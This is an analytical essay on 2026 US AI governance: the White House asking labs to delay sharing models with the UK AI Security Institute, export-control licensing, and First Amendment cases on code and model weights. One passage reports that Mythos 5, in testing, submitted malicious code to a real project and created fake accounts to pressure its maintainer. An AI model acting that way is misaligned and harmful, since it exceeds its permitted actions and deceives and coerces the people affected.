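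The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to see the secret US AI evaluation framework (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

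It is therefore unclear whether the framework limits sharing with foreign governments. In mid-October, Conner (2026) listed this as unanswered in *The Many Open Questions*, along with which models the framework covers. The order and the British case suggest that US agencies expect to go first, but neither shows that the framework forbids sharing afterward.

Two later announcements did not settle the matter. On September 30, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Londono (2026) describes this in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path toward self-regulation. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents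 involving their models, but this statement creates a legal duty only if a statute or regulation supports it.

### What the British institute received before September

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic gave non-public models, documentation and tools to the institute and its American counterpart in 2025. The public record of the institute's access is incomplete. In a January 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister declined to give ongoing updates on which models the institute was testing.

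In April 2026, the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on June 16 that the institute had both Mythos and Fable before their release.

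The June letters interrupted the AI Security Institute's testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute apparently had Mythos 5 again by July, because its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an incident with the model that the institute identified during cybersecurity tests that month.

### The September request and its reversal

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some US organizations without first giving it to the UK's safety testing institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its prerelease testing. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

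Politico reported on September 24 that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appeared to have agreed, but neither company commented on the request.

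Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also covered these models. Once a model is on public sale, British testers can use it as ordinary customers, but they lose time to test it before release and possibly the deeper access that developers gave them in the past.

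The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the institute early access without displeasing the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two news reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9, so the gap in access to that model was probably at least a month.

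The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require them to. The AI Security Institute's publications show that its work continued. Besides its October study of the Mythos 5 incident, *Updates on AISI's work* lists two studies from October 26, one on filtering the training data of open-weight biology models and one on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools. Much of such research does not require access to closed models before their release.

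### Should US agencies test first?

A senior US official told Politico that the United States should review the models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

This is a reasonable argument for a short head start. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find some in government systems, and officials would want to fix them before more people have the model. But the policy may not have been as consistent as the official claimed. The institute had received earlier models before release, although US agencies may have seen those first as well.

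The main objection is that testing by an ally is itself a safety measure. A second team may find flaws that the first one missed, and it does not answer to the same government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's prerelease tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. In April, the British government used its findings on Mythos to warn businesses about cyberattacks (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). A delay could therefore leave British hospitals and banks less prepared, and American users exposed to flaws that only the British team would have found.

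Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. That would be a loss, because the US government also buys these models and wants American companies to lead the market, whereas a foreign tester has somewhat different interests.

However, outside testing has its own risks. In the July incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that this caused no real-world harm and has since strengthened its security and monitoring. US officials did not publicly cite the incident as their reason. It is a reason to ask how safely an outside body can run a dangerous model, but not to exclude that body before examining its precautions.

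On balance, the two governments could get most of what they want by testing a model at the same time. If US agencies need a few days alone with it to protect their own systems, they could set the length of that period and tell the institute when it will end.

### What a company risks by refusing

The September request had no legal force of its own. The Office of the National Cyber Director does not administer the EAR, and nobody has published a regulation or order authorizing the request. The unenforced control on advanced weights was still on the list in September, but it had never covered access to a hosted model. A developer that let the institute test a model over the internet would probably not have broken any export rule.

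Even so, by the government's account, Commerce used the June letters to restrict Anthropic's models after the company turned down a request to fix or withdraw one of them. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary review. Cooperation did not guarantee protection from such controls either, since Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before its release.

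OpenAI complied with a similar request that June, limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that export controls had become an implicit threat to every developer. The timing makes this argument plausible, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate.

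Commerce would have trouble justifying a letter aimed only at the British institute. The June order rested partly on the risk of diversion to hostile military intelligence bodies, and an allied government's testing team is an unlikely route for that. Commerce could instead restrict a model for all foreign persons again, whether or not a court would uphold that order.

The government also has other powers. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding among the promising ones. The voluntary review also creates commercial pressure. hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the government helps to choose who gets early access, and that a developer can learn whether a classified threshold covers its model only by taking part.

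### Can anyone challenge a request in court?

A lawsuit against the September request would have faced several obstacles. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies, courts generally review only final actions with legal consequences. The government could argue that a request has no legal consequences because the company can refuse it. Executive Order 14409 also creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had departed from the order's voluntary process.

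A company would have a better case if it could show that officials had threatened to punish it for refusing, though a threat made in private may be hard to prove. The institute would have an even weaker case than a company, since it has no legal right to the models and the companies chose to withhold them.

Time is another obstacle to litigation, since a court may take months to decide a case and the administration reportedly reversed this request within weeks. A company may also prefer to preserve its relationship with the government. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get faster and better results than litigation, as it seemed to do for Anthropic in June. This may be good advice for one company, but it means that courts rarely get to rule on the limits of the government's power.

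### How a formal license differs

The company has more options under a formal license requirement than under a request, because it can read the rule and apply for permission. The table compares a request with the two kinds of license requirement.

| Question | Request like that of September | Private letter from BIS | Published license requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ignoring it break the law? | No | Yes, if the letter is lawful | Yes |
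| Where can the company read the requirement? | Possibly nowhere | In the letter | In the EAR |
| Can the company apply for permission? | Only informally | Yes | Yes |
| Does the company have a right to an answer? | No | Yes, if it applies | Yes |

BIS must generally decide a license application within 90 days or refer it to the President, although some delays do not count toward the limit. It must also explain an intended denial, and the applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department. A developer that was asked outside the licensing process to keep a model from London could not use these procedures to find out why, or for how long.

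The formal process has serious weaknesses too. License applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, so applying for one might have delayed the British tests longer than the request did. Court review is limited because ECRA exempts BIS's licensing decisions from the ordinary review provisions of the APA. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it usually can't ask a court to overturn a denial just for being unreasonable.

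A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for a formal body of the kind the executive order avoided, partly because unpredictable interruptions could push foreign users toward Chinese models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the President restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Such a written rule would be an improvement if it also set a short deadline for decisions about allied testers. Without a deadline, an informal delay of a few weeks could become a lawful delay of several months.

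Under the current system, if an official asks the California lab to delay sharing a model with a British or Japanese safety institute, the lab should ask the official to put the request in writing, name the law that applies, and say when the delay will end. The official may decline to answer, but the lab would then have a record that it received a request and not an order.

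## Free-speech limits on licensing

The California lab can post its refusal training online without a license because BIS chose to exclude published information from the EAR. BIS could narrow that exclusion, as it has for encryption software and gun files. Congress could also pass a law requiring a license before anyone publishes a safety method. Either step would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The amendment would probably protect a paper from such a rule, but courts have not settled whether model weights are speech.

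### Prior restraint

A prior restraint stops people from saying something until an official allows it, whereas an ordinary law punishes them afterward. Requiring a license to publish is a typical prior restraint. Courts distrust such requirements because officials can use them to hide abuses of power, and because people who need approval may censor themselves.

The Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints are unconstitutional. But as Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, explained, the government may be able to overcome that presumption by surrounding the license with strict safeguards. The Supreme Court listed three in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

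1. The restraint lasts only for a short, fixed time.
2. A court can review the decision promptly.
3. The official, not the speaker, has to go to court and justify the restraint.

The justices have since disagreed about whether the third safeguard is necessary in every licensing system.

The government can also try to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, it persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to block a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

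### Regulating what a thing does

The government has more freedom when it regulates what a thing does. In 1968, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government wanted to keep the draft running smoothly and was not targeting his message. Under the resulting test, a form of "intermediate scrutiny", a law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than necessary.

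Computer code is hard to place because it can both explain a method and carry it out. Harold Abelson, an MIT professor who gave evidence in *Bernstein*, used an ancient way of finding square roots as an example. Guess the answer, divide the number by the guess, take the average of the guess and the result, and repeat. Starting from a guess of 1, the square root of 2 comes out as follows:

(1 + 2 ÷ 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5

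(1.5 + 2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.417

The true value is about 1.414. A programmer can read these steps in source code to learn how the method works, and a computer can run the same code to calculate the answer. If the government restricts the code, a court has to decide whether it is restricting an explanation of the method or a tool for carrying it out.

### Three encryption cases

In the 1990s, the government required a license to export most encryption source code in electronic form, but generally not the same code printed on paper. Three people challenged the rules in court.

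Philip Karn asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book that contained encryption source code. The department said the book was not subject to its rules, but it classified a diskette with the same code as a defense article. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey ruled for the government. He assumed without deciding that the code was speech, and applied the O'Brien test because the government wanted to keep foreign targets from hiding their communications, not to suppress ideas. Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because the code was already available abroad, but Richey held that whether it was pointless was a foreign policy judgment for the President.

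*Karn* has little value as precedent today. It is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in an unpublished judgment, *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997). In January 2000, new rules effectively lifted export restrictions on publicly available encryption source code, and Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he had gotten everything he wanted "for all practical purposes".

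Daniel Bernstein had more success in court, at least for a few months. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he developed an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of them, although it later dropped its claim to the paper. In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him 2 to 1.

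Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing requirement was a prior restraint. It lacked the necessary safeguards because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and did not have to defend a denial in court. She kept the holding narrow, noting that much software is not expressive and giving no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson dissented because he saw encryption source code mainly as a tool exported for its function.

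The *Bernstein* opinion is no longer binding. In September 1999, the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing became moot and never took place. Other judges can still find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive.

Richey and Fletcher disagreed mainly about what a court should examine. Richey examined the government's reason for restricting the code. Fletcher thought that reason was irrelevant to a prior restraint and looked at how much power the licensing rules gave officials. If BIS applied the current licensing system to publication, the system would have trouble passing her test because it still allows referral to the President and limits court review.

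Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a license for an electronic version containing the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. When deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict code, a court should consider what the code does. The government would have to show that the harm was real, "not merely conjectural".

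*Junger* is the strongest precedent of the three because it still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the license requirement was constitutional. The rules had changed while the case was pending, so the court sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new ones.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

The dispute over code moved from encryption to guns in 2013, when the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take its files for 3D-printed guns offline. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the export rules during the company's lawsuit, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey took legal action against the company after a settlement.

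In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give people in the state digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is protected speech. Judge Krause (2026) rejected this argument in February, writing for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. She reasoned that an act is not speech just because it can teach someone something, and gave robbing a bank as an example. She held that a challenger must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. If the code is purely functional, the First Amendment does not apply, and the government need not satisfy even intermediate scrutiny.

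The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech. They ranged from printer-ready designs to plain text about firearms law. The company had not explained what each file did, and it had turned down a chance to add details to its complaint.

The ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection because it confirmed that code can be speech. This seems too optimistic for companies whose customers run their code without reading it.

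Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argues that the federal appeals courts disagree. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reported in September that the Court had told New Jersey to respond. The Court may still decline to hear the case, but a decision could settle whether courts should follow *Junger* or the Third Circuit.

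### A safety paper

A license requirement for publishing AI safety papers would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Even Nelson, who would have ruled against Bernstein, relied on the encryption rules not restricting printed articles. Calling the license an export control would not help the government much, because a paper on the public internet reaches both Americans and foreigners. Fletcher also noted that preventing a speaker from reaching a foreign audience raises First Amendment concerns.

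This protection should extend to detailed instructions. Fletcher thought Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than his source code. The California lab could therefore publish a step-by-step recipe for refusal training. The government would have a better chance of blocking an answer key that contained unpublished instructions for making a nerve agent, but it would still have to prove that publication would cause direct and immediate harm.

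Some safety methods are statements of values. For example, a developer may write a document describing how its model should behave and train the model to follow it. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems. The concern is well founded because a license based on a document's contents would let officials decide which values a company may endorse.

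### Source code for safety research

The First Amendment gives safety code good protection if other researchers will read it. Suppose the lab publishes an interpretability tool with the paper that relied on it, and other researchers study the code to check how the experiment worked and to adapt the method. In Ohio, *Junger* would protect the code without proof that researchers use it this way. In New Jersey, the lab would need to show how researchers use the code to communicate. A court in California could choose either approach, since *Bernstein* no longer binds it.

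The government could argue that most safety code is more functional than Snuffle. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a component that Bernstein had left out, whereas a safety tool may work as soon as someone installs it. This argument is strongest for a compiled monitoring program that its users never read. But under *Junger*, the government would still have to explain what real harm the source code could do, which would be difficult for a tool that only checks a model's outputs for deception.

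### Are model weights speech or machinery?

The argument that model weights are speech starts with the choices developers make in building a model. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set alignment objectives and shape guardrails. That argument concerns models' outputs, but the same choices also shape the weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) similarly argues that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication of open models.

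Weights can also support a scientific claim. If the lab trains a model to deceive and publishes it so that others can try to detect the deception, the weights are part of the evidence. They resemble Snuffle, which Bernstein wrote partly to show that a hash function, which the government did not control, could be turned into an encryption system. It should not matter that few people can read the weights, because the court in *Junger* protected source code, which most people cannot read.

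The argument that weights are machinery rests on how people use them. A programmer can learn the square-root method by reading the source code. A neural network trained to estimate square roots might give similar answers, but its weights would look like meaningless numbers. Nobody writes those numbers to communicate, and most people who download a model want to run it. In this respect weights resemble the navigational charts that Krause discusses, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information.

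The argument that model weights are machinery is stronger for most releases than for a small model published with a paper, because interpretability researchers study such a model's weights to learn how it works. A court that follows Krause could treat the small model's release as speech and the release of a popular chatbot's weights as the distribution of a product.

Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to require a license for some of them. It would have a reasonable case if it limited the requirement to models that can help people make weapons, had evidence of that ability and decided applications promptly. Its case would be much weaker if officials could refuse a license because they disliked the opinions a model expressed.

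### A hosted model's answers

Barthold argues that the First Amendment protects a model's answers because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because the company exercises editorial control over its model's output. The first reason is more convincing, because nobody at the company sees a particular answer before the user does.

That right mainly helps American users. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, so a safety researcher in London would have to rely on the company's right to speak to a foreign audience. The June 2026 order to Anthropic in effect cut off American users too. It also had some of the faults that Fletcher found in the encryption rules, because it covered nearly every kind of answer and had no fixed end date. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion's lawsuit made the related argument that the models' outputs were "informational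 materials", but no court ruled on it.

The government would reply that it was restricting a powerful tool, not the tool's output. That fairly describes a model that breaks into computers for its user, but not one that explains a news story. A license requirement that covered only dangerous answers would therefore be easier to defend.

### Vagle's proposal for licensing weights

Vagle argued in October 2026 that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible because a government that waited for the courts to settle that question before adding protections might have its licensing system struck down in the first lawsuit.

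Such a system could follow the *Freedman* safeguards. BIS would publish clear criteria, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. It would have to decide within a few weeks, and the developer could publish if BIS missed the deadline. To block a release for longer, BIS would have to go to court and present its evidence.

One objection is that judges are poorly placed to assess such evidence, some of which would be classified. Richey made a similar point in *Karn* when he refused to second-guess the President on encryption. Another objection is that a deadline could force BIS to allow a release before it understands the model, and nobody can recall weights after publication. These objections justify giving officials enough time and judges expert help, but they do not justify unlimited discretion. Even if courts decided that weights are machinery rather than speech, the safeguards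 would still help developers, who would know the criteria and get a timely answer.

### Publishing and private help

Private technical help has less protection than publication, even when it consists entirely of words. In 1978, the Ninth Circuit read the arms export rules on technical data narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, but still let the government control data directly related to weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The Court distinguished such help from independent speech, which the ban did not cover.

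The Court's decision would help the government defend a license requirement for the California engineer who wants to give unpublished training settings to a Beijing lab on the Entity List. The decision concerned terrorist groups, however, and the Court did not suggest that Congress could ban advice to every foreign organization. The engineer's best argument would be that a safety method does not threaten national security, but courts often defer to the government on such questions.

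The First Amendment strongly protects papers and written recipes that a lab publishes, and gives fairly strong protection to source code that researchers use to explain their work. Most other sharing depends on the regulations for protection. If BIS amended section 734.7 to require a license for publishing the weights of powerful open models, a developer could plausibly challenge the rule in court but could well lose. A lab would have an even weaker claim if BIS put private transfers of closed weights back on the control list.

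## Whether the law should make an exception for safety

The First Amendment gives little protection to an engineer who wants to give a listed laboratory in Beijing unpublished advice on making its model safer. Whether the engineer may do so depends on the export regulations, which the government could change. A safety exception would allow a transfer because it reduces danger, even if the recipient is a rival. The EAR have no such general rule. The exclusion for reporting software flaws comes closest, but it applies only to the entries on hacking. Older precedents exist in the rules on technical standards and nuclear accidents, and in a Cold War decision to share locks for nuclear weapons.

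### Standards work with listed companies

A technical standard is a shared specification, such as the one that lets any 5G phone work with any 5G network. Engineers from competing companies write standards together and may have to explain unpublished details of their own technology. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies needed a license to share most such details with the Huawei engineers who were helping to write the same standards.

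The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed several attempts to fix this, according to its *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). Within a week of listing Huawei, BIS issued a temporary license that covered work on 5G standards. It removed that part in August 2019 because it believed the existing rules already allowed the work. It also posted an advisory opinion on how the publication exclusion applied to Huawei, but later withdrew it. In June 2020, BIS let companies release low-level technology to Huawei in standards organizations, but most commenters said they still did not know what they could share when other listed companies took part.

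The 2022 rule extended the permission to the rest of the Entity List and added some software. It lifted only the license requirement that came from the list's main provision, section 744.11. More than 400 organizations that BIS had listed since June 2020 were also subject to other provisions, so a company still had to find out who was taking part and which rules applied to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) solved this by moving the permission to section 734.10, which makes it an exclusion from the EAR. Technology or software that a company releases for standards work is now outside the regulations if it is EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or covered by one of a few named entries, mostly on encryption. The standard must also be published already, or the participants must intend to publish it.

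Each company decides for itself whether it meets these conditions, without applying to BIS or notifying it. The company can also keep its own details confidential, because only the standard has to be published. More sensitive technology remains subject to export controls.

BIS justified the rule mainly by the need to preserve American influence, concluding that losing leadership in standards would threaten national security far more than releasing low-level technology to listed companies. Safety played a smaller part. BIS pointed out that American and Russian aviation officials both belong to the UN body that sets air safety standards, and one commenter warned that listed companies might stop reporting security flaws if other members shut them out. The rule is therefore a good precedent for sharing technology with rivals, but a weaker one for doing so for safety reasons.

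The exclusion applies to any industry, so it can already help AI safety researchers. Suppose the California lab and a listed Chinese institute are writing a public standard for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests. The lab may explain unpublished EAR99 methods for that purpose without a license.

The exclusion may go further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* (text as of June 2025) includes "implementing" or "applying" a standard in standards work. A standard can be any document that sets out rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Read literally, this could cover an engineer who shares unpublished settings to help a listed lab follow a published standard on refusal training. Relying on this reading would be risky, because BIS wrote the rule for "legitimate" standards work and would probably not accept a standard drafted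 only to justify a private transfer. The exclusion also does not lift Treasury sanctions or the limits on US persons' support for weapons programs.

### Help in a nuclear emergency

The nuclear technology rules contain an exception for safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* allows Americans to help prevent or correct a radiological emergency at certain nuclear facilities, including foreign ones under international safeguards (inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons). The emergency must be current or imminent and pose a significant danger to people outside the site. The Energy Department must also judge that nobody can deal with it by other means. The helper notifies the department in writing and may go ahead unless the department objects within 48 hours.

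Routine safety advice to an existing civilian reactor abroad takes longer to authorize. The helper has to identify the safety standards the advice will address, and the department must approve in writing within 45 days. Neither provision allows the transfer of sensitive nuclear technology, however urgent the problem.

Energy Department officials keep control of each case, whereas the standards rule leaves the decision to companies. The officials have to act quickly in an emergency, because failing to respond counts as permission.

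A similar rule could be useful for AI. Suppose criminals discover a jailbreak that makes the Beijing lab's model plan attacks on hospital computers, and the California lab has an unpublished filter that blocks it. Under such a rule, the California lab could notify BIS on Monday and send the filter on Wednesday. But agreeing on what counts as an emergency would be harder. A reactor accident happens in one place and instruments can measure the radiation, while people may disagree about how dangerous a jailbreak is, as Anthropic and the government did in June 2026.

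### Locks for Soviet weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) takes the example from *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of how countries transfer nuclear safety and security technology.

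They give two reasons why the sharing was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The US government was also sharing its own technology, so it did not have to write a rule that private companies could interpret for themselves.

A filter that screens a model's incoming requests is like such a lock because it is a separate part that doesn't make the model more powerful. Refusal training is less like a lock because it changes the model itself. To explain it fully, the California lab might have to describe how it trains models in general.

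Technical cooperation also depends on relations between governments. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the two countries' scientific cooperation to their political opening in the early 1970s. Work on civil nuclear safety and security soon followed, and China was an eager latecomer. About ten years ago, the two countries opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, and in July 2026 experts met at the center for unofficial talks instead. An exception for AI safety would permit researchers to cooperate, but governments and companies could still be unwilling.

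### Would a safer rival make everyone safer?

The argument for an AI exception begins with the fact that harm from AI can cross borders. Someone could use the Beijing lab's model to attack a bank in California. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably makes a model less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. A country could benefit from giving the technique to a rival if doing so lowered the risk worldwide and revealed nothing sensitive.

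Some safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, can make the model both less harmful and better at its tasks. A safety method can also make a model reliable enough for an army to adopt.

Safety methods differ in their military value. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is of little use to an army, but training that makes an AI agent follow long instructions exactly could be very useful. An exception for everything developers call "safety" would cover both.

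An exception for safety is hard to write because an outsider can't easily check why someone is sharing a method, and an exporter who wants to avoid a license has a reason to claim the purpose is safety. The existing exceptions depend on facts that are much easier to check. The standards rule depends on whether the work is for a published standard, and the nuclear rule on whether an accident threatens people near the site. An AI rule would work better if it named particular activities, such as blocking dangerous requests or repairing a reported flaw.

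### What publication cannot do

The California lab can already free its unpublished details from the EAR by publishing them, and researchers cooperate a good deal in the open. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-authors.

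Whether publication is enough depends on why a company keeps something secret. If secrecy gives the company a commercial advantage, it probably won't share the information with a Chinese competitor even if the law allows it, so an exception would change little.

The harder case is a secret that protects people. A company that has found a new jailbreak may want to send other developers the training examples that defend against it. Publishing the examples would teach attackers how the jailbreak works, so private sharing is clearly better. This argument does not extend to the California lab's methods for monitoring its own users, because a rival could learn to evade them. An exception would therefore fill a fairly narrow gap, consisting mainly of unpublished methods that a rival can use to protect its own model but not to attack anyone else's.

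### Legal doubt

Unclear rules can also discourage lawful sharing, and the standards dispute is good evidence of this. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed organizations took part. Some of those bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One commenter expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organization might attend. BIS received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, most from groups that wanted looser controls, but the agency had little reason to exaggerate the damage done by its own regulations.

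AI companies have described a similar problem with testing whether their models could help someone make weapons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so a lab may need permission to show them controlled material even in its own office. Permission can take a month or more, while labs often try to finish their tests within weeks. A lab may respond by using only American experts or by testing less thoroughly. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

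Bloomfield and colleagues also note that an American who tests a model by getting it to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry about breaking the rule against supporting weapons development. They argue that an honest test does not break that rule, which seems right, but they want BIS to confirm it.

If the sharing is already lawful, BIS can publish guidance saying so, which would be simpler than creating a new exception. A badly drafted exception can add to the confusion. Companies complained that the definitions in the 2020 standards rule discouraged them from taking part in standards work. Another commenter warned that, to comply with the 2022 version, standards bodies would have to separate their standards work from their other activities and monitor what members told each other. Small research groups, unlike large companies, usually can't afford lawyers to manage such requirements.

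However, guidance is less dependable than a regulation. BIS withdrew its advisory opinion on Huawei, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic contradicted BIS's published advice on cloud services. Guidance would be enough to reassure researchers about ordinary testing, but a lab that wanted to send unpublished work to a listed organization would be safer with a regulation.

### Which topics carry the least risk

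Bucknall and colleagues considered which areas of technical safety are most suitable for cooperation between rivals. They assessed four areas for the risk that cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. Their findings are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and they did not estimate the benefits of cooperation.

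| Area | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data center's equipment and security, and a partner may build in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what developers should report after an AI incident | Governments may promote rules that favor their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or research software | A partner may put them to harmful use or tamper with them |
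| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Tests may reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to get better performance from a model |

They found verification and protocols the least challenging. Verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, so it does not usually make models more capable. Protocols put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Partners could reduce the risk of hidden flaws in a verification system by developing it openly and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

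The other two areas also contain safer topics. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, reveals little, and so do shared tests for false or biased answers. The techniques an evaluation uses to draw out a model's best performance can be more sensitive. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

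These findings do not match the gaps in the law well. Protocols carry little risk, but the standards exclusion already covers much of the work on them. Verification needs an exception more, because a device that reports how someone uses an AI chip might require detailed knowledge of the chip, and the standards exclusion does not cover most listed chip technology. The four areas also do not include methods for training models to behave well, such as the California lab's refusal training, so the paper offers little support for an exception that would cover those methods.

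### A treaty that would restrict research

Some safety advocates want governments to limit certain AI research instead of making it easier to share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) a threat to human survival.

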